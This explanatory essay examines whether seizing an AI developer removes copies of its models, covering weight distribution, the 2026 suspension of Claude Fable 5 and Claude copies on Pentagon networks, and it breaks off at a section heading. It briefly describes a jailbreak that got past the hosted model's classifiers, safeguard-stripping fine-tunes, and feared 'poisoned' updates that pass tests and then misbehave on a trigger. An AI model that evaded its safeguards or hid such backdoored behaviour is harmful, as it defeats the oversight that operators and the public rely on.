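# Whether controlling an AI developer's systems removes ungoverned copies of its models

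## What a copy of a model is and what control of its developer covers

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of numbers, called weights, which its developer stores in files like any other data. The developer trains the model by running a vast number of examples through it and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts.

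Copying a model's finished weights costs almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original. A government that takes over a developer to control its model may therefore gain the company's data centres, accounts and staff while copies keep running elsewhere. Central control means command of a developer's own servers, accounts, staff and contracts, however it is obtained. It certainly covers some copies, but which ones it misses depends on where the weights had already gone.

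### Running a model, with or without its developer

To run a model, a computer loads the weights into memory and combines them with the user's input through a long series of multiplications and additions. The software for this is easy to get. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips to hold them can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

Most people who use commercial models never hold the weights. They type into an app, or their own software sends requests through an API (an interface by which one program calls another), and servers belonging to the developer or its cloud partner send back the answer. The copy on those servers is a hosted copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, says that hosting lets the developer monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the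 safeguards or discontinue the model. The developer can do this because every request passes through a machine it controls.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. People often loosely call such models open source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch. They can still run or alter it using only the weights. Once someone downloads a copy, the developer loses all the control that hosting gave it over that copy.

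A model with one trillion weights (also called parameters), each stored in 4 bits, takes up 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes (GB) at 8 bits to the byte. A line that carries 1 gigabit per second can move that file in 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

Real models come close to this. In *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports that a one-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, released with 4-bit weights, is a 594 GB download. It would take 79 minutes on the same line. Another programmer ran it on two desktop Macs with 512 GB of memory each, at about 15 tokens (word fragments) a second, which is slow for a business but usable for one person. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It would take three and a half hours to download on that line and would still fit on a portable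 drive.

The 67-minute figure applies only if the sender is willing or nobody is watching the line. A developer guarding its own copy can slow a thief by limiting how fast data leaves its systems, because the file is so large. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the security measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. They include such limits on the systems that hold the weights, and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. If a limit held outgoing traffic to a hundredth of the speed above, the same 500 GB would take more than four and a half days to transfer, which would give someone more time to notice. Anthropic called its bandwidth controls preliminary, and they protect only the copies inside its own systems.

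### Six places a copy can be

| Where the copy is | Who holds the weights | What central control offers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | Full command: stop, alter or delete |
| Partner clouds | A cloud company, under contract with the developer | Much the same, if the cloud company cooperates |
| A customer's own network | The customer, sometimes with no outside connection | Contract terms and the supply of updates |
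| Public download | Anyone who wants it | Requests to websites to take the file down |
| A leak or theft | Someone who may be unknown | Nothing direct |
| A derivative or imitation | Whoever made it | Nothing direct |

The second row involves a party that the developer does not own. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes control over releases as a triangle of laboratories, governments and cloud providers. It cites reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted US officials to a weakness in Claude Fable 5 before the government restricted access to that model. A copy held by a customer is even further from the developer's control. Anthropic had placed Claude in classified government environments before its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over military use, and a developer may have no connection to such a network.

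When a model is available for public download, the remaining point of control is the distribution host, a site or service that stores models for others or runs them. Hugging Face, the best-known host, can delete a model's page. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier for casual misusers but a weak one for motivated people, who can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Some releases have no central host. The French company Mistral published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, describes BitTorrent as designed to escape control by any one party.

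Theft is the least documented of the six. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, though it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, since neither a successful thief nor the victim has much reason to disclose a theft.

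Derivatives are models made from another model's weights. The maker may fine-tune the weights (train them further on a smaller set of examples), merge them with those of another model, or compress them by storing each one less precisely. All of these take far less skill and money than training from scratch. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A derivative's weights differ from the original's, so a search for exact copies of the original file would miss it. A developer can also imitate a model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. This carries over some of the abilities but none of the weights. Deleting every copy of the original would not remove the imitation.

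### Ways of taking control, and what each transfers

Governments have several routes to central control, and what they obtain differs a good deal:

- A regulatory order leaves the company in private hands and takes over one decision, such as whether it may go on serving a given model and to whom.
- Nationalisation transfers ownership, and with it the servers, accounts, contracts and stored weights. It does not transfer the staff's willingness to stay.
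- A compulsory production law, such as the US Defense Production Act of 1950, gives the state a priority claim on what the company makes. Whether it can force a company to make something new is unsettled.
- A court order binds the parties it names, and can require them to hand over or delete what they hold.
- Physical seizure yields buildings and machines, and whatever the new occupants can get to work without the old staff's passwords and know-how.

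The Cairo Review treats seizure as the far end of a continuum and expects Washington to start with reporting duties, then set conditions on release, and then require secure facilities for selected models. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, distinguishes three things the state might demand along the way: an existing version of a model, the latest version, or a say over what the company builds next. Each demand needs more cooperation from the staff than the one before, and the most important researchers can leave most easily.

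All five routes put the government in the developer's position, which gives it no access to copies the developer could not access. NTIA states that developers who have published weights cannot rescind access to them. Unlike the developer, a government has power over other people within its territory, but the takeover does not add to that power.

### Stopping the next model and removing the last one

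Much of the current debate about controlling AI concerns models that do not yet exist. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in an essay of 30 November 2026 that the US government have authority to block training or releases, and that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Such measures could be very effective at controlling the future output of a few companies with huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but they would not delete model files already on other people's disks. NTIA similarly says that restrictions on the availability of weights work best on models that developers have not yet widely released.

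Shutdown powers address existing copies of a model when those copies are hosted. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that was still in a House committee in late November 2026, would require large operators to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems whose training cost over $100 million in computing. If an operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year for the bill to apply. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Those terms are serious for a company like OpenAI, but somebody running a downloaded or stolen copy in a rented data centre earns far less than $500 million from it and would be unlikely to receive such an order.

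### Knowledge, access and authority

Removing an existing copy requires knowing where it is, being technically able to act on it, and having legal authority over the people holding it. Assessing any case means asking who has each of these.

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI now sits on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. The developer has records of hosted copies. For downloaded copies, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that there is no central point from which to observe their use. Developers can try to mark a model so that its outputs carry a hidden signal (a watermark) or so that its derivatives can be traced back to it (a fingerprint). Both are harder to sustain once outsiders hold the weights, and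 neither would reveal a copy that its owner runs entirely in private.

Whoever runs the machine a copy is on has technical access to it, meaning they can stop, change or delete the copy. On an isolated network, that is the customer's own administrator. In a rented data centre, it is the tenant. The data centre's owner also has a cruder form of access, since they can cut the power without knowing what is running.

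Authority is weak without the other two. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use. Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway, and Meta had no practical means of enforcing the licence. Enforcement is more likely to work for large or heavily used models, since these are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, whose owners and assets a court can locate. NTIA names this dependence on data centres as a factor in how well takedown requests work.

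Knowing who has a copy is separate from being able to delete it. A cloud company may be able to delete a copy that it does not know it is storing, and a developer may know which customer has a copy but be unable to do anything about it. A working copy is ungoverned if every authority that could limit its use either does not know who holds it or cannot in practice reach the holder.

### How complete removal has to be

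Suppose that 1,000 copies of a model exist and that an authority has a 99 percent chance of removing each one, independently. On average, ten copies would survive. The chance of removing all of them is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. To have a 50 percent chance of removing every copy, the authority would need about a 99.93 percent chance of removing each one.

Treating each copy's survival as independent is a simplification, because one distribution host may delete hundreds of copies at once and one unfriendly state may shelter as many. This clustering makes both complete success and large failures more likely than the sum implies, while the average number of surviving copies stays at ten. Those survivors can also be copied again. If each of the ten holders sent the file to one new person over the 1-gigabit line, and every holder then kept doing the same, seven rounds would bring the total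 to 1,280 copies in under eight hours. Storing them would take only disks, but running them all at once would take chips, which are much harder to get.

If an authority removes 990 of 1,000 copies of a model, whether the remaining ten amount to failure depends on its aim. It has done well if it wants to make misuse rarer. But if it wants to keep a dangerous ability from a determined group, it fails if that group obtains even one copy.

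### Whether the missed copies matter

The best argument that central control suffices is that, even if all of this is true, old copies lose their importance. jhallard calls a model that the state has forced a company to hand over a "depreciating asset", because within a quarter it is no longer at the frontier, and within a year it may trail what capable hobbyists run at home. A stolen copy would lose its value in the same way, since it gets no updates and the developer has the researchers and computing power that would produce its successor. On this view, whoever controls the leading developers controls the only models that give anyone a decisive advantage, and can wait for the rest to become outdated.

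That is a good argument about advantage but a weaker one about absolute danger. In cyberwarfare, jhallard's example, a side with last year's model may well lose to a side with this year's. But the weights do not decay, so a model that can help someone make a pathogen today can give the same help in five years, unless defences have improved. People can also keep fine-tuning an old copy, and the copy that escapes may not be an old one.

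A stolen copy falls behind the models hobbyists use only because newer open-weight models keep being released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lead of the best closed models over open-weight ones at under a year. So as the copy becomes outdated, the models anyone can run without permission become more capable. If governments took control of the developers and halted progress, any copies they had missed would remain among the best models in existence.

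## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a hosted model suspended by order

Central control is most likely to work on a model whose weights no customer receives. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict such a model three days after its launch, and Anthropic switched it off for all customers worldwide that evening.

### From launch to suspension

Anthropic launched one model under two names on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was open to all customers and ran behind safety classifiers, automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without those filters, and only a small group of customers could use it, according to the launch notice from Amazon's cloud business (AWS, 2026). If a request to Fable 5 looked harmful, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic also insisted on keeping customers' prompts and answers for 30 days because,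 AWS explained, some patterns of misuse do not show in a single exchange.

Customers could use Fable 5 through Anthropic's own services, through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and through other companies' products built on these. Google Cloud listed the model's retirement date as no sooner than 8 June 2027.

Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, uses several media reports to recount the events leading to the suspension. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording prompts that gets past a model's safeguards. They had used it to obtain information about cyberattacks that Fable 5 should have withheld. Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. David Sacks, a White House adviser, later wrote that the administration had asked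 Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company was given 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts come from interested parties.

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence from his department, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June,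 and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after it went down.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An IP address gives at best a rough location, and a payment card does not show citizenship. Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

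Business customers made it harder to exclude only foreign nationals, because Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of those customers' employees. A company's sales software or coding tool may send requests to Claude through an API on behalf of its whole staff, so a foreign employee can use the model without logging in to Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to trace such indirect routes as well as direct logins.

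After two weeks, the government narrowed the suspension of Mythos 5, letting a set of US organisations use the model again on 26 June, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Approving a short list of organisations is feasible for a model with few customers, but Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, the commercial model it was recalling. A developer needs very little information to shut off a hosted model for everyone, but shutting it off for only one class of people requires user records that the developer may never have collected.

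### How the model left Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Service notices from that night show the suspension spreading from Anthropic to its partners and then to their customers. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves Anthropic's status entry, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the one from AWS. The suspension then reached a reseller (APIYI's *claude-fable-5 supply paused*, 2026), a workplace software company (Pingoru's *Notion incident*, 2026) and a web hosting company (Pingoru's *Netlify incident*, 2026).

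| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 pm, 12 June | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts the suspension of its app and API |
| 9:26 pm | AWS posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 10:25 pm | APIYI pauses supply |
| 11:04 pm | Notion disables Fable 5 in its product |
| 4:25 am, 13 June | Netlify reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing |

These are the times of the notices, so access may have ended somewhat earlier or later, and the 8:50 pm entry is correct only if IsDown reports times in universal time. Even so, the AWS notice came just over four hours after the directive.

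Amazon's customers could use Fable 5 through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operated itself, or through Bedrock, Amazon's own service for running models from several developers. Anthropic had to ask Amazon to cut off access on Bedrock, and AWS wrote that Anthropic wanted access revoked "for all users in all regions". AWS had been offering Fable 5 on Bedrock from Stockholm as well as Virginia, so the US government's letter to Anthropic ended a service in a Swedish cloud region without involving any Swedish authority.

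GitHub (2026), a Microsoft subsidiary, announced on 12 June that it had suspended Fable 5 across all versions of its coding assistant, Copilot. The evidence for Foundry, Microsoft's main service for business customers, is thinner. The State of AI, a secondary account, reports that Microsoft's services lost the model along with Amazon's, but Microsoft's launch post still had no suspension note in August. Microsoft states in its general description of Claude on Foundry that the models run in its Azure data centres while Anthropic operates them. If that held for Fable 5, Anthropic could have stopped serving it there without Microsoft's help.

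Of the cloud providers, Google left the least public record of the suspension. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the model's arrival on 9 June but contain no entry for its removal through the end of the month. We can only infer from Anthropic's statements that Google's customers lost access. Anthropic announced that it was removing access for all users, and when the order was lifted, it promised to bring the model back to the large clouds "as quickly as possible", which suggests that those clouds had stopped offering it.

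Amazon had the most room to refuse to suspend the models, because it operated Bedrock and Lutnick had addressed his letter to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig evidently thought a provider might continue, since it advised clients to check whether any of their providers was still routing requests to the suspended models. But Amazon had little reason to continue. Its own chief executive had raised the alarm, and continuing would have meant defying its supplier and probably risking export penalties. Microsoft owned the machines under Foundry, but Anthropic operated the system that ran on them, so Microsoft would have had to take over that system to keep the model running against Anthropic's will. Companies further down the chain had no choice. Netlify only passed requests on to Anthropic, so its customers' requests failed.

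Anthropic could have refused too, but it would have faced prosecution. If Sacks's account is right, Amodei refused when officials merely asked, and complied only after a legal order. The technical work was quick after that.

### What the order left in place

Anthropic, AWS and GitHub wrote about access in their notices and did not mention deleting weights. Lutnick's order concerned giving the models to foreign nationals and did not require Anthropic to delete them. Fable 5 was available again a day after the order ended, which is consistent with the files having stayed in storage. No one has shown that the number of copies of the model changed between 11 and 13 June.

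The June suspension stopped the model from answering anyone, which largely served the government's immediate purpose. An authority that wanted to remove the capability permanently would also need every cloud company to erase its copies and backups, and a way to check that they had. The suspension tested neither. Users also kept any answers they had received in the three days before the shutdown.

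RANE (2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned, some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, went to Opus 4.8 instead. Because Fable 5 was hosted, Anthropic could make that change for every user at once.

### The case for the order and the case against it

Lutnick wrote in his letter that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The laws he cited let the government restrict exports of civilian technology that could serve intelligence purposes. He gave no specifics about the threat. Nolan also relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the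 White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak revealed no unusual capability. Officials had given the company only a verbal description of the technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report showed. The Atlantic Council notes that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

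An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same risk, because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. The official and Anthropic did not fully answer each other's points. The demonstration may have drawn out only modest abilities, as the company maintained, while officials worried about what a better jailbreak would draw out of a stronger model. Anthropic conceded that people would probably find broad jailbreaks eventually. Neither the report nor the evidence behind the letter is public, so outsiders cannot tell which side judged the danger better.

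The objection does bear on how much a shutdown can achieve, because if another model can do the same thing, suspending Fable 5 removes only one source of help. GPT-5.5 is also a hosted model, so the government could in principle have sent OpenAI the same letter. If the matching model had open weights, no company could have suspended every copy.

The order came about quickly and with few checks. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

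To get the order lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks in the models, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos, according to Cyber Security News's (2026) summary of the letter of 30 June. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. The Atlantic Council complains that the parties negotiated these terms in private, leaving the next company with no rule to follow. It wants Congress to require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before any such suspension, and to have emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. The June order lasted less than three weeks, so it would have met the 30-day limit. The finding of harm would have been harder to make, because Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led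 to harm.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

An export normally moves something from one holder to another. When a person in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, they receive text, and the weights stay on the server. On that reading, the text might be an export if it contains technical information that the law controls, but the model has not been exported. The opposing argument is that hosted access should count as exporting the model, because someone who can ask it unlimited questions has most of the benefit of owning it. A foreign intelligence service, for example, would care little whether it had the weights or a login.

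Lutnick took the broad view when he withdrew the controls, writing that the models no longer needed a licence for export, re-export or transfer, "including deemed export" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Greenberg Traurig likewise advised clients to treat API calls and use by foreign staff as possible exports. The Atlantic Council accepts that export controls can reach AI but thinks them a poor fit here. It argues that such controls work by targeting defined uses, such as building a weapon, whereas this order cut off a whole class of people from a running service regardless of how they used it.

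Anthropic complied and the government withdrew the order, which left the question open. If a court sided with the narrow reading, the government would need another power to suspend a hosted model, perhaps one like the AI Kill Switch Act. Export law would still cover a developer that sent weights to a foreign customer, so it would apply most clearly to copies that the government cannot switch off remotely.

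### What users and governments did next

The documented switches were mostly to other Anthropic models. Notion moved its customers' automated agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and APIYI and GitHub pointed users to the remaining Claude models. On 29 June, with the suspension still in force, several other Claude models became generally available on Microsoft Foundry, according to Virtualization Review (2026). The vendors' notices record these decisions but not how many users followed. Customers who switched to Opus 4.8 were as exposed to a suspension as before, since a second letter could have removed that model just as fast.

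Others talked of leaving hosted American models altogether. In Fortune, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described a surge of interest in "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under a country's own control. The same day, the magazine ran an article about the opportunity the suspension had created for open-source AI, especially cheaper Chinese models. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was an obvious candidate for customers who wanted their own copy. A large move to GLM-5.2 is plausible, but neither the opinions and plans reported in Fortune nor the vendors' notices show how many customers switched. Download counts would not show this either, because many people download a model and never use it.

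Politicians reacted most strongly in Europe. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost a tool they were using. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Australia. VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* cites a Reuters report that governments allied to the United States were discussing some form of trusted access. The European Commission's plan to triple data centre capacity dates from 3 June, before the shutdown.

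Independence would be slow and expensive for Europe. Nolan cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggested smaller models that run in smaller data centres. Either way, customers who lost access to a model on a Friday evening have a new reason to want one they hold themselves, so each use of central control may increase the number of copies outside it.

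### Why it worked in hours

Every condition for removal was in place on 12 June. Anthropic knew which clouds ran the model. Anthropic or Amazon could stop each service, and the Commerce Department had the legal authority to make Anthropic act. The three cloud companies were American, and none is known to have resisted. Most important, Anthropic had never offered the weights to customers, so customers had no copies to track down. Under those conditions, central control can end all hosted access to a model within hours. But Anthropic could not have switched off a copy on a customer's isolated network, such as those where the US military used earlier Claude models.

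## Claude on Pentagon networks: copies the developer cannot reach

Claude was the first AI model that the Pentagon brought into its classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly because the company might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic filed two lawsuits, which put on public record what a developer can and cannot do to a copy on a customer's own network. The company swore that it could not reach such a copy, and by August the government no longer disputed this.

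### How Claude gets onto a classified network

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. It gets them through partner companies, including the software firm Palantir. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a model enters service. Anthropic supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test it with prompts that resemble real work, comparing its answers with reference results and people's answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but neither runs nor supervises the tests. If the model passes, it goes into service on a network that the Pentagon keeps separate from the public internet.

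The weights then stay exactly as they were on delivery. A software company can patch an ordinary program, but to change Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train a new model, which must pass the same tests before it replaces the old one. The customer therefore decides whether and when its copy changes. Fable 5, the hosted model that Anthropic switched off in June, worked quite differently:

| Task | Fable 5 on hosted servers | Claude on a classified network |
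|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | Anthropic kept them for 30 days | Anthropic cannot see them |
| Blocking a request | Anthropic's safety classifiers | Anthropic's monitor scores prompts but cannot block them |
| Replacing the model | Anthropic, whenever it chose | The department, after testing |
| Shutting it down | Anthropic, or Amazon on its own service | The department or its contractors |

### Anthropic's claim that it has no kill switch

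Anthropic testified in a declaration, a written statement made under penalty of perjury, that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the model is in place. Anthropic also cannot see the monitor's risk scores. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the second lawsuit, adds that there is no back door or remote kill switch and that its staff cannot log in to a department system to change a running model.

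Anthropic has no technical way to enforce its rules on Pentagon networks. Its usage policy for the Pentagon forbade lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, but only as a contract term, and the company could not see whether the department complied. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude was used in the raid that captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations. If the official was right, the company had to ask a business partner how Claude had been used.

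The government raised one qualification. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations, said Anthropic engineers with security clearances might work on a deployed model. Anthropic replied that only the department could give them access and they would work under its supervision.

At a hearing in San Francisco on 24 March, the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter a deployed model. According to S&P Global, the government also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, although it said an audit was under way. The government's position is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, because the Pentagon controlled the machines and had as much interest in proving that Anthropic could interfere as Anthropic had in denying it. It is still weaker evidence than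 a published inspection would be.

### From a kill switch to a poisoned update

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

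Michael wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. In a declaration of 17 March he called it "reasonably likely" that the company would do so before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only future updates. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the department's true concern. They now feared that Anthropic would deliver a new version of Claude that it had secretly sabotaged, or "poisoned".

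A developer could in principle train a model to pass its tests and then misbehave when it meets some rare signal. This fear is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on a remote connection. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, so testers can only sample its behaviour. But the Pentagon never explained in the record why its own testing would miss such sabotage, and Judge Rita Lin observed that many other defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly. That is persuasive about Anthropic's motives in 2026, but much less so about what the company might do under new owners.

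### Two courts and two designations

On 26 March Lin blocked the government's actions, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them, and that the narrower of the two laws, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not apply to it. Hamilton had conceded at the March hearing that Hegseth's social media post banning military contractors from any business with Anthropic had no legal effect. He also conceded that Hegseth's letters to Congress lacked the discussion of milder measures that the law requires.

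The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and Anthropic had to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. That court declined in April to suspend it and heard argument on 19 May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* quotes Judge Karen Henderson calling the designation "a spectacular overreach". Judge Gregory Katsas was more receptive to the Pentagon. He told the lawyers to set aside the kill switch, because the department could still worry about the model being unpredictable and about soon needing a newer one.

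On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Katsas writing for the majority. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. Anthropic's motives did not matter, although Katsas accepted that the company might have noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Henderson dissented. In a passage quoted by Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

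One designation is therefore void and the other remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could be used against every government contractor (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing that month.

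The majority's reasoning points to the one kind of control Anthropic keeps over an isolated copy, which is whatever limits it trained into the weights. Those limits work without a connection, but the company cannot tighten or relax them after delivery.

### What a takeover of Anthropic would bring

Suppose someone seized all of Anthropic's data centres, accounts, staff and contracts. Claude would keep running on the classified networks even if the new owner shut down all the data centres, because the two are not linked. The accounts would not let the new owner log in to a Pentagon system or see what its users had typed. The engineers could access a deployed model only if the Pentagon invited them in. Under the contracts, the new owner could protest, sue or end the agreement, but none of these actions would stop a copy that was already running.

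The new owner would still control the next model, however, and could withhold it, leaving the Pentagon's copies to gradually fall behind. The Pentagon evidently cared about this. It already had working copies of Claude when it spent months bargaining with Anthropic and threatened to compel it, and a senior official admitted to Axios that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. In April, with the designation in force, the government was still discussing with Anthropic how to use its newer Mythos model. With the weights, the Pentagon had a tool that nobody could switch off, but it still needed Anthropic's permission to use Claude more widely and still depended on Anthropic for newer models.

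The new owner could instead deliver a sabotaged model. The department's testing would then be the only protection, so the poisoned-update argument is more relevant to a hostile takeover than it was to Anthropic.

### Beyond the developer but still governed

Anthropic cannot reach the Pentagon's copies, but their holder is known and can remove them. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. The department is also subject to the President, Congress and the courts. Trump's directive and Lin's injunction both bound it within a single month, although neither addressed how the military may use a model.

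Removing Claude from Pentagon networks was slower than shutting off a hosted service. Other agencies could cut the connection. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude on the day of Trump's directive, and the Department of Homeland Security planned firewall rules to keep its staff off Anthropic's tools. The Pentagon's 180 days would have run out on 1 September, but ETV Bharat still described the removal as continuing later that month. The isolation of the Pentagon's networks explains only part of the delay. The military had also built Claude into its work and needed a replacement, and Lin's injunction may have slowed the removal too.

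The Pentagon wanted Claude removed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had repeatedly offered to help, while Hegseth insisted that the company keep supplying its services for up to six months. The case therefore did not test whether a developer can recall a model from a holder that wants to keep it. If Anthropic had demanded its weights back and the department had refused, the company could have gone to court, but it could not have deleted the weights itself or checked whether the department had.

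It is also not entirely clear who holds the "Pentagon copy". Main contractors receive models, and cloud companies help to test them. The court's account does not establish whether department staff can copy the weights themselves or only use a service that a contractor runs inside the secure network. An order to remove every copy would have to apply to all of these companies and cover their backups. The department's contracts give it legal power over them, but it still needs to know what each one stores.

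A governed copy can still be unsafe. Anthropic's complaint was that a lawful authority might use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Taking over the company would give a government no new way to prevent these uses on its military's networks. It would have to forbid them through the military's chain of command, which it could have done without the takeover.

### How such a copy could become ungoverned

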